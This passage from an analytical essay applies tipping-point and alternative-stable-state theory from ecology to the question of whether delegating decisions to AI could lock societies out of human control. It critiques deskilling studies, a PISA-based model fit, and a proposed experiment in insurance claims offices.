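Ritchie and colleagues tested the law on a small model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the land and air reflect more than about 53% of incoming sunlight. The monsoon recovered in one run where the reflected share peaked 2 percentage points above this level and stayed above it for 11 units of time. It shut down in another where the share peaked 3 points above the level and stayed above it for 13.3 units. The law holds only for slow changes and small overshoots. Random disturbances replace the sharp limit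 with a probability of tipping, which is above zero even if the driver never reaches the fold.

Applying the law to human control would require knowing d and the position of the fold, and both are unknown. The law also requires a driver that returns to its earlier level, so it applies more to regulation, prices or temporary surges in use than to AI capability.

People could also act during the overshoot itself. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, looked for the cheapest action that keeps a system from tipping while a disturbance carries it past its fold. They used the simplest equation with a fold,

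dx/dt = λ − α(t) + u(t) − x²

where λ is the safety margin, α(t) is the disturbance and u(t) is the corrective action. The cost is the sum of u² over time, so a small effort for a long time costs less than the same total effort in a short burst. They prove that a disturbance of a given shape has exactly one critical speed. Played more slowly it tips the system, and played faster it passes before the system can respond. This lets them replace the original problem with an easier one, in which they look for the cheapest correction that leaves a disturbance exactly at its critical speed.

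That solution has no margin for error, because at the critical speed the system ends on the unstable threshold, where the smallest further shock could tip it. A cautious regulator would therefore have to do more than the minimum. The method also assumes that the disturbance eventually fades. If AI capability had moved permanently past the fold, the correction would have to be permanent too, unless somebody changed the feedbacks in the meantime. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk call their work a first step and tested it on examples inspired by climate science and neuroscience, not on social systems.

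### Many sectors

A society's hospitals, banks, courts and other institutions may tip at different pressures. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied the same problem in landscapes.

*Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world* (Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt, 2021) adds space to the standard equation with two stable states, so that each place influences its neighbours and conditions differ from place to place. Passing a fold then often tips only part of the area, with a lasting boundary between the tipped part and the rest. The paper's examples include the border between forest and savanna in Gabon and an algal bloom that covered only part of Lake St. Clair in July 2015. In *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023), mixed states similarly remain stable well beyond the tipping point of the model without space.

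Strong coupling removes the mixed states. The boundary between two regions takes up space, and takes up more when places influence one another more strongly. When Bastiaansen and colleagues strengthened this influence in an area of fixed size, the mixed states disappeared, leaving a single jump. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes a related effect in fragmented habitats, where a whole system can tip once the coupling between local populations exceeds a critical strength.

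A small example shows both effects for delegation. Take the minimal model with r = 3.8 and three sectors that differ only in how fast people take decisions back. Banks have b = 0.9, insurers 1.0 and courts 1.1. If the sectors are separate, each one's reinforcement depends on its own delegation share. If they are fully coupled, it depends on the average share of all three. (The sector names are only labels, since nobody has measured these rates.)

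| Sector | Reclaim rate b | Tips when pressure exceeds | Returns when pressure falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, alone | 0.9 | 0.075 | Never |
| Insurers, alone | 1.0 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| Courts, alone | 1.1 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| All three, coupled | – | 0.097 | 0.044 |

With separate sectors, delegation rises in three steps instead of one jump. The sectors return in the opposite order, except the banks, which tipped first and never return by this route. At a pressure of 0.08, delegation is 66% in the banks, 12% in the insurers and 9% in the courts, so the 29% average is not representative of any sector.

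With coupling, all three sectors switch to AI control at the same pressure, 0.097. The banks hold out longer than they would alone, because they still deal with insurers and courts that make their own decisions. The courts switch much earlier than they would alone, and they recover only when the pressure falls to 0.044, rather than 0.125. The banks now recover too, which they would not do alone. In this example, coupling helps the weakest sector, the banks, and harms the strongest, the courts, both in keeping human control and in regaining it.

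Recovery can also be easier when only part of a system has tipped, because the surviving part can spread. In Bastiaansen and colleagues' model of a uniform landscape, the more stable of two states spreads into the other. The direction of spread reverses at a driver value called the *Maxwell point*, where both states are equally stable. Their example equation has folds at about −0.385 and +0.385 and its Maxwell point at 0. If the whole landscape has tipped, the driver must go back to −0.385 for the old state to return, but if a patch of the old state survives, it starts to spread as soon as the driver drops below 0. By analogy, a few organisations that kept working without AI could contribute more to recovery after a loss of control than their size suggests, provided that others could learn from them and hire their staff.

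Someone could also protect particular sectors on purpose. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) adjusts local conditions in a model with eight successive folds and moves the fifth from a driver value of 0.32 to 1.0. At 1.0, the unadjusted system has tipped completely, but the adjusted one has tipped only in part. The method achieves this by keeping the places meant to survive just below their local tipping points. In the three-sector example without coupling, raising the courts' reclaim rate from 1.10 to 1.13 brings their r/b below 3.375, which removes their fold.

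### Interventions tested in models

*The enrichment paradox* tests two ways of making people work without AI, both at an AI capability of 0.9, above its critical value. In the first, a rule requires people to do a fixed share of tasks themselves. With no rule, average human capability ends at 0.159 of its maximum. A 10% share raises it to 0.218, 20% to 0.305, 30% to 0.418 and 40% to 0.528. Only the 40% share exceeds the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. The abstract correctly reports that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability than no practice, but that gain is from a very low base.

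The second is unreliable AI. Capability ends at 0.127 if AI never fails and at 0.346 if AI is unavailable in a quarter of the time steps. The paper calls this antifragility, a benefit from disorder. In the equations, a failure has the same effect as a practice day because both make people work unaided, and similar shares of unaided work give similar results. A planned practice day seems preferable because a hospital can choose when to hold it. The simulation includes the effect of failures on skill but not the harm they would do.

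Solving the paper's skill equation shows how much practice a fully dependent population would need. If people delegate everything outside the required share m, and the small amount of learning from zero skill is left out, skill settles above zero only if

m > β/(α + β)

where α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. The paper fits these rates to school mathematics results in 15 countries and gets 0.013 and 0.004, so m has to exceed 24%. At 20%, skill settles at about 0.04 even with the small extra learning included, far below the simulated 0.305. The simulated agents start out skilled, and their AI can do only 70% of tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Either way, people would remain less skilled than an AI at 0.9 and would have a reason to delegate again as soon as the rule ended. Mandatory practice of this size raises the floor under human skill without leading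 back to the human state.

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi prove that adjusting reliance on AI more slowly protects learners who are less skilled than the AI but makes dependence more likely for those who are more skilled. With AI skill at 0.5 and their default rate of forgetting, a learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks slides into dependence at the default speed of adjustment, but recovers if adjustment is six times slower. A learner with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 37% recovers at the default speed and slides into dependence at the slower one. The outcomes differ because the less skilled learner is increasing delegation and the more skilled one is reducing it, and slower adjustment delays both changes.

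The recommended intervention is therefore for learners to cut their reliance on the AI twice as fast as usual when it does worse than they do, but increase it at the usual speed when it does better. In these equations, this enlarges the basin of the skilled state only for learners who are already better than the AI, because nothing changes for the others. A rule that also made people slower to increase their reliance would help both groups.

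Two further interventions make delegation less attractive, which partly makes up for AI capability not going down. One adds a fixed penalty to every delegated task, which in the model has the same effect on delegation as making the AI less skilled. On a scale where the worst possible work has a loss of 1, a penalty of 0.08 makes an AI with a skill of 0.9 as attractive as one at 0.7 without it, and raises the delegation share at the saddle from 5% to 18%. Even a perfect AI would be only as attractive as one at 0.72, so the skilled state would survive.

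The other intervention penalises detected AI-generated work, and the penalty grows with the AI's remaining errors. With perfect detection, an AI at 0.9 becomes only as tempting as an unpenalised one at 0.68. But an AI at 0.99 is still as tempting as an unpenalised one at 0.90, so this penalty shrinks as AI improves, while the fixed cost does not. Neither intervention does much for people who have already lost their skill. For a learner whose skill has fallen to 0.05, the fixed cost would have to be at least 0.89 before they began to delegate less to an AI at 0.9.

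## What would count as evidence of two stable states

Observation is needed to show that a real system has two stable states, because a model can only show that they are possible. Ecologists have looked for them in lakes, forests and tidal communities for half a century, and have learned which observations are evidence of two stable states and which only appear to be.

### The tests ecologists use

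If a system has two stable states, copies of it that start from different points under the same conditions should end up in different states. Scheffer and Carpenter cite flooded gravel pits in one area of the UK. Some became clear lakes and others turbid ones, depending on how the gravel had been dug out, and they stayed that way for decades.

A brief push should also have a lasting effect. In one of the turbid gravel pits, a temporary cut in the fish stock produced a long-term clear state. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, treated similarly, stayed clear and full of plants for six years but then began to revert. A study that ended after five years would have counted the treatment as a success.

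The third test is to raise the driver slowly, lower it again, and see whether the system returns by a different path. This test is easy to get wrong because any system that responds slowly will seem to have a hysteresis loop, even if it has only one stable state. Suppose delegation has a single equilibrium, always equal to the driver, and a return time of three years. If the driver rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years and falls back over the next ten, delegation is at 0.26 when the driver passes 0.5 on the way up and at 0.69 when it passes 0.5 on the way down. Stopping the driver at 0.5 on the way down and waiting would distinguish the two cases. After nine years delegation in this example would be at 0.51, whereas in a system with two stable states it could stay high indefinitely.

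Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, add a fourth test, which is whether identical copies treated identically drift apart by chance. They also apply two criteria from Connell and Sousa (1983). The contrasting states must occur in the same environment, and each must last until every individual present at the start has been replaced at least once. Without the second criterion, a stand of old trees that can't reproduce would count as a stable state until the trees died.

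Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments that used one of the four tests. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen of the other 21 found alternative stable states and 8 found none. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found two states, compared with 3 of the 9 conclusive field experiments.

Strictly applied to human control, the replacement criterion would require waiting until everyone who learned their job before AI had retired, which will take another thirty or forty years. Until then, a society that seems to manage well with heavy delegation to AI may be relying on those people's skills.

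### Jumps, clusters and pooled data

People most often cite an abrupt jump as evidence, but it is weak evidence because the driver may have jumped too. If a supplier halves the price of its AI system overnight, delegation may shoot up in a market with only one stable state. A steep but reversible response to the driver can also produce a jump. Even long records can mislead. Schröder and colleagues note that the sudden ecosystem shifts in the North Pacific, a much-cited example, look like part of a regular long cycle in longer data. Statistical methods can separate these cases, but they need long records with many shifts, as Scheffer and Carpenter point out, and society as a whole has only one record, with at most one shift.

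A *bimodal* distribution, one with two clusters, is also ambiguous evidence. A survey might find that most firms delegate either under 10% or over 70% of their decisions to AI. That could mean two stable states, or it could mean that the sample includes different kinds of firms, such as bakeries and software companies, that delegate different amounts.

A researcher also has to measure the feedbacks that could maintain each state, as *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* did for temperate forests in the Northern Hemisphere. It found that these forests tend to be either mostly evergreen or mostly deciduous, more than the environment alone can explain. Trees surrounded by their own leaf type grew 4–43% faster, survived 14–17% more often and had 4–7 times as many young trees establish themselves. In simulations, feedbacks of this kind were necessary and sufficient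 to produce two forest states. For delegation, the equivalent would be to measure how much faster a firm hands decisions to AI, and how much more slowly it takes them back, when its suppliers and competitors have already delegated theirs.

Pooling many experiments has not helped ecologists much in detecting thresholds. In 2020 a group combined 36 meta-analyses, with 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertiliser, fishing and other pressures. None of the 36 showed two clusters of responses, and in only three did the spread of responses widen as expected above a threshold. But the group's simulations showed that a modest amount of noise hides real thresholds, and other ecologists replied that pooling also hides them when each ecosystem has its threshold in a different place. Pooled studies of AI and skill would have the same weakness. If radiologists tip at one delegation share and translators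 at another, average skill across professions declines smoothly.

Neither a jump nor a smooth average is strong evidence for or against two stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter suggest putting the burden of proof on the claim that a system has only one, because people who wrongly assume this may believe that they can easily undo the damage. This is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't evidence of how many states a system has. To prove that there is only one, you would have to start the system from every possible point and watch it converge. Schröder and colleagues counted 21 conclusive experiments, 8 of which found no second state, which suggests that the answer varies from system to system.

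### What the deskilling studies measured

No study has applied these tests to control over institutions, as far as the literature covered here goes. The nearest evidence concerns skill.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, and a control group had no AI. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and drew on input from teachers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. While students had AI, GPT Base improved their performance by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. After losing access, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

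The experiment had a proper control group, and it shows that the system's design matters as much as its presence. But the 17% gap is between two groups who were both learning new material, so students who let GPT-4 solve the practice problems may have learned less without forgetting anything. The gap was also measured only once, so we can't tell whether the students caught up later.

*The enrichment paradox* uses this result and three others to estimate β, the rate of forgetting in its skill equation. The other three appear here as that paper reports them.

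| Group | Exposure | Loss attributed to it | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with GPT-4 | 4 sessions | 17% | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists with AI | 12 weeks | 21% | 0.020 per week |
| Drivers using GPS | 36 months | 30% | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots | 240 months | 38% | 0.002 per month |

The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and the 21% is the relative fall in how often they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, once they worked without AI. That is a large loss for twelve weeks, and its speed makes it hard to interpret. Lost knowledge might take months to rebuild, but if the doctors had got used to letting the software watch the screen, their attention might return within days. Another twelve weeks of measurement without AI would distinguish these explanations, but the figures Park and colleagues use include no such follow-up.

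The 38% for pilots is the share who failed basic tasks of situational awareness, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. Park and colleagues treat it as a 38% loss of skill because nearly all of these pilots had once mastered the tasks, but a failure rate depends on where the pass mark is. If every pilot had lost 5% of their skill and 38% had previously been just above the mark, 38% would still fail. The pilot studies also found that pilots kept their motor skills well while their cognitive skills declined. This matters for the choice of state variable, because "skill" in a profession may be several quantities with different forgetting rates.

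The GPS figure is the weakest of the four. The underlying study found a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and changes in spatial memory, and a correlation doesn't give the size of a loss.

Park and colleagues calculate β from the loss and the length of exposure alone:

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time

Any loss over any period gives some β, so the formula fits every row perfectly and can't fail. The paper concedes that estimates from a single time point have no degrees of freedom. It also describes the four rates as differing by a factor of about 25, but that figure comes from dividing a rate per session by a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the endoscopists' rate is 0.085, about 43 times the pilots'.

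It matters more for the two-state question that the formula omits the learning rate α and that none of the four figures includes a later test of whether skill came back. Park and colleagues nevertheless cite the school experiment as preliminary support for two basins. They say that students who kept some practice "recovered fully" while the others showed lasting deficits. But the tutored students had hardly fallen behind, so they had little to recover from, and one round of results can't show that a deficit lasts.

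The wider literature has the same gap. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the early AI studies do not establish that any decline persists after people stop using AI. They describe a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. People who wrote with a language model remembered fewer quotations from their own essays and showed lower connectivity between brain regions while writing. Eighteen volunteers then switched conditions for a single session. This comes closer to a withdrawal test than the other studies do, but it is too little data to trace a recovery.

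### The fit to school mathematics scores

In its most ambitious use of data, *The enrichment paradox* fits its skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The scores come from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the fit has an R² of 0.946. Only three parameters are the same for all the countries: the rate of learning, the rate of forgetting and a factor that converts skill into PISA points.

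The paper's model needs both of its equations to produce two stable states, but Park and colleagues fit it without the equation for delegation. Instead, they set each country's delegation share using internet adoption, which ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022.

When delegation is taken as given, the skill equation has only one stable state. Skill rises at zero, because the equation lets people learn a little even with no skill, and falls at its maximum, because some work is always delegated. The rate of change is quadratic in skill, so it crosses zero only once in between. Fitting this equation to data therefore wouldn't test the claim of two states, even if the R² were 1.

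The nineteen years of scores also cover too little of the curve to establish where the decline would end. At the fitted rates, a country with 90% internet adoption would eventually settle at less than 1% of maximum skill. If the unit of time is a year, it would take about 240 years to lose half of its skill, starting from the 2003 OECD average.

Several things besides delegation could explain the fit. Internet adoption figures include both pupils who watch lessons online and pupils who copy answers. The OECD average fell 28 points, from 500 to 472. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began before COVID-19, but 17 of the 28 points were lost after 2018, in the period that included the school closures. They acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause.

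Whether their model beats simpler ones depends on how its parameters are counted. They compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Their model has a BIC of 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for an exponential decline. The exponential model has a fitted starting level for each of the 15 countries. The skill equation also needs 15 starting levels, which three shared numbers can't supply, so they presumably come from each country's first score. Counting them as parameters would add about 69 to the model's BIC, raising it to about 590, the worst of the three.

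The fit does help to narrow down one quantity, the learning rate, which the OECD average alone could not determine. The 15 countries together put it between 0.008 and 0.038. The share of tasks that a fully dependent population would have to practise unaided could then be anywhere from 10% to 33%, with a central estimate of 24%. This assumes that internet adoption is a fair measure of delegation, which is doubtful.

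### Work that people take back

The reclaim rate b determines whether the minimal model has a fold, so the natural evidence to look for is cases in which people took work back. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration has tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills by issuing safety alerts, the first in 2013, recommending that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Park and colleagues cite these alerts as a precedent for mandatory practice. The alerts show that a regulator can discourage delegation while the automation is working well and without waiting for prices to change. They don't show how much more pilots flew by hand or whether their skills improved, and a recommendation to practise still leaves the autopilot in charge of most of the flight.

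Stories about companies that replaced staff with AI and then rehired people aren't enough to estimate b, the rate at which people take back delegated tasks, because they leave out the delegations nobody reversed. An estimate requires a list of delegated tasks drawn up before anyone knows which will be reversed. If a researcher followed 200 such tasks for two years and people took back 30 of them, b would be −ln(0.85)/2, or about 0.08 per year, and a task would stay delegated for about twelve years on average. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as taking work back. Rehiring ten people to apologise for a chatbot's mistakes, for example, would not count if the chatbot still made the decisions.

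The average reversal rate would still not be enough, because b is constant in the minimal model but may in practice fall as delegation rises. So the researcher should compare the reversal rate in firms that delegate 20% of their decisions with the rate in firms that delegate 60%, and record why each reversal happened. The reasons matter because a reversal after a visible failure shows that the correction mechanism works, while a reversal after a price rise shows only that the firm responds to the driver.

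Pauses by AI developers need the same care. When a company stops training a model, or suspends its use inside the company, it shows that somebody there has the authority and the technical means to stop. That is part of effective control, but stopping is different from taking work back. If the research waits until the pause ends, the company has reclaimed nothing, and its delegation share will probably return to its earlier level. If staff do the work themselves in the meantime, the fall in output measures how much of their ability remains. A useful record of a pause would give its start and end, which systems it covered, which work continued and who did it, and which permissions the AI systems got back. A pause in training alone leaves existing models at work, so it slows the driver but provides almost no evidence about b.

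### A study that could tell the models apart

A good test needs many similar institutions that respond quickly. Suppose an insurer has 60 claims offices that all use the same AI system at the same price. For a few months, head office sets the share of consequential claims that the AI settles without an effective human check. The share is 10% in 30 randomly chosen offices and 30% in the other 30. After that, each office sets its own share. The minimal model, with b = 1 and an outside pressure of 0.05, gives three different predictions.

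| Version of the model | Offices starting at 10% | Offices starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reinforcement, r = 3 | Fall to 6% | Fall to 6% |
| Squared reinforcement, r = 5 | Fall to 7% | Rise to 73% |
| Linear reinforcement, r = 5 | Rise to 80% | Rise to 80% |

Only the middle row has two stable states. The offices that start low are as important as the others, because without them the linear model could also explain a rise from 30% to 70%. In the middle row, going from 30% to 60% would take an office about 2.7 times as long as people take, on average, to reclaim a decision. That is about 14 years if they take five years, but eight months if they take three months. Fast-moving workplaces are therefore the place to start. Scheffer and Carpenter similarly recommend small, fast ecosystems as a guide to large, slow ones.

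The second part of the study is a temporary disturbance, modeled on an experiment in *Alternative stable states in the intestinal ecosystem*. In that experiment, 58 rats were given different amounts of an irritant in their drinking water for a limited time and then kept under identical conditions. After 38 or 45 days, both their gut bacteria and their inflammation fell into two clusters. The insurer would similarly take offices that have come to delegate most of their claims and switch the AI off for different lengths of time, from none to several months. All of the offices would then get the same system back on the same terms.

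The published models disagree about what happens next.

| Model | While the AI is off | After the AI returns |
|---|---|---|
| One stable state | Skill recovers | All offices drift back to the same delegation share |
| Battu, with γ = 2 | Skill recovers above a threshold and keeps falling below it | Offices that recovered stay skilled at moderate AI use |
| Huang and Vishnoi; *The enrichment paradox* | Skill recovers in every office | The result depends on how long the AI was off |

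In the bottom row, the useful evidence comes when people regain access to AI. Park and colleagues propose removing AI and watching for a failure to recover. But in their own equations people relapse only after they regain access, so an experiment that never gave the AI back would not detect the trap.

Huang and Vishnoi's model shows how long a push might have to be. At the paper's default settings, a learner whose skill has dropped to 0.2, working with an AI whose skill is 0.5, catches up with the AI after 2.1 units of time without it. The learner will then go on to full skill if they delegate less than a third of their tasks. After only half a unit without AI, the learner's skill is 0.27. If they then start delegating again at 20%, delegation passes a third within about one more unit, and skill declines towards zero. A trial of only short pauses would see every office relapse, which a model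 with one stable state also predicts.

The third part is a timed run without AI. Some safety writers have suggested 72 hours, which is long enough for a backlog to build up. The insurer would tell its offices the month but not the day, since staff who know the date can prepare. It would record how long each office takes to return to an acceptable error rate in settling claims, and what share of its normal workload it handles. The AI could keep running out of sight of staff so that the insurer can compare its decisions with theirs. In a hospital, the AI would also have to be able to raise an alarm, and the first trial should be in a simulator.

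A single run measures only where an office is, so it can't show how many stable states there are. Runs in offices with different delegation shares can provide more evidence, because they show how steeply the ability to take work back declines as delegation rises. If a correction needs one human ability that shrinks in step with delegation, an office that delegates 80% of its claims should take back work at 20% of the speed of an office that delegates almost nothing. If it needs two such abilities, one to notice the error and another to redo the work, the speed should be 4%. In the simple equations for correcting failures, the first case gave one stable state and the second gave two. The difference between 20% and 4% is large enough to detect in 60 offices, even with noisy data.

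The insurer would have to keep the same version of the AI throughout, because offices that switched to newer models would be responding to a changing driver. Connell and Sousa's criterion is harder to meet, because the trial would have to continue until the original staff had left. That is realistic only in workplaces where staff stay for a year or two.

Even a clear result would apply first to offices of that kind. A head office can overrule them, and they can still hire people trained before AI. A whole society in which every employer had delegated the same work would have no such head office and no such people to hire. A trial that found only one stable state in the claims offices would therefore leave open whether a second one appears once the outside supply of skilled people has gone.
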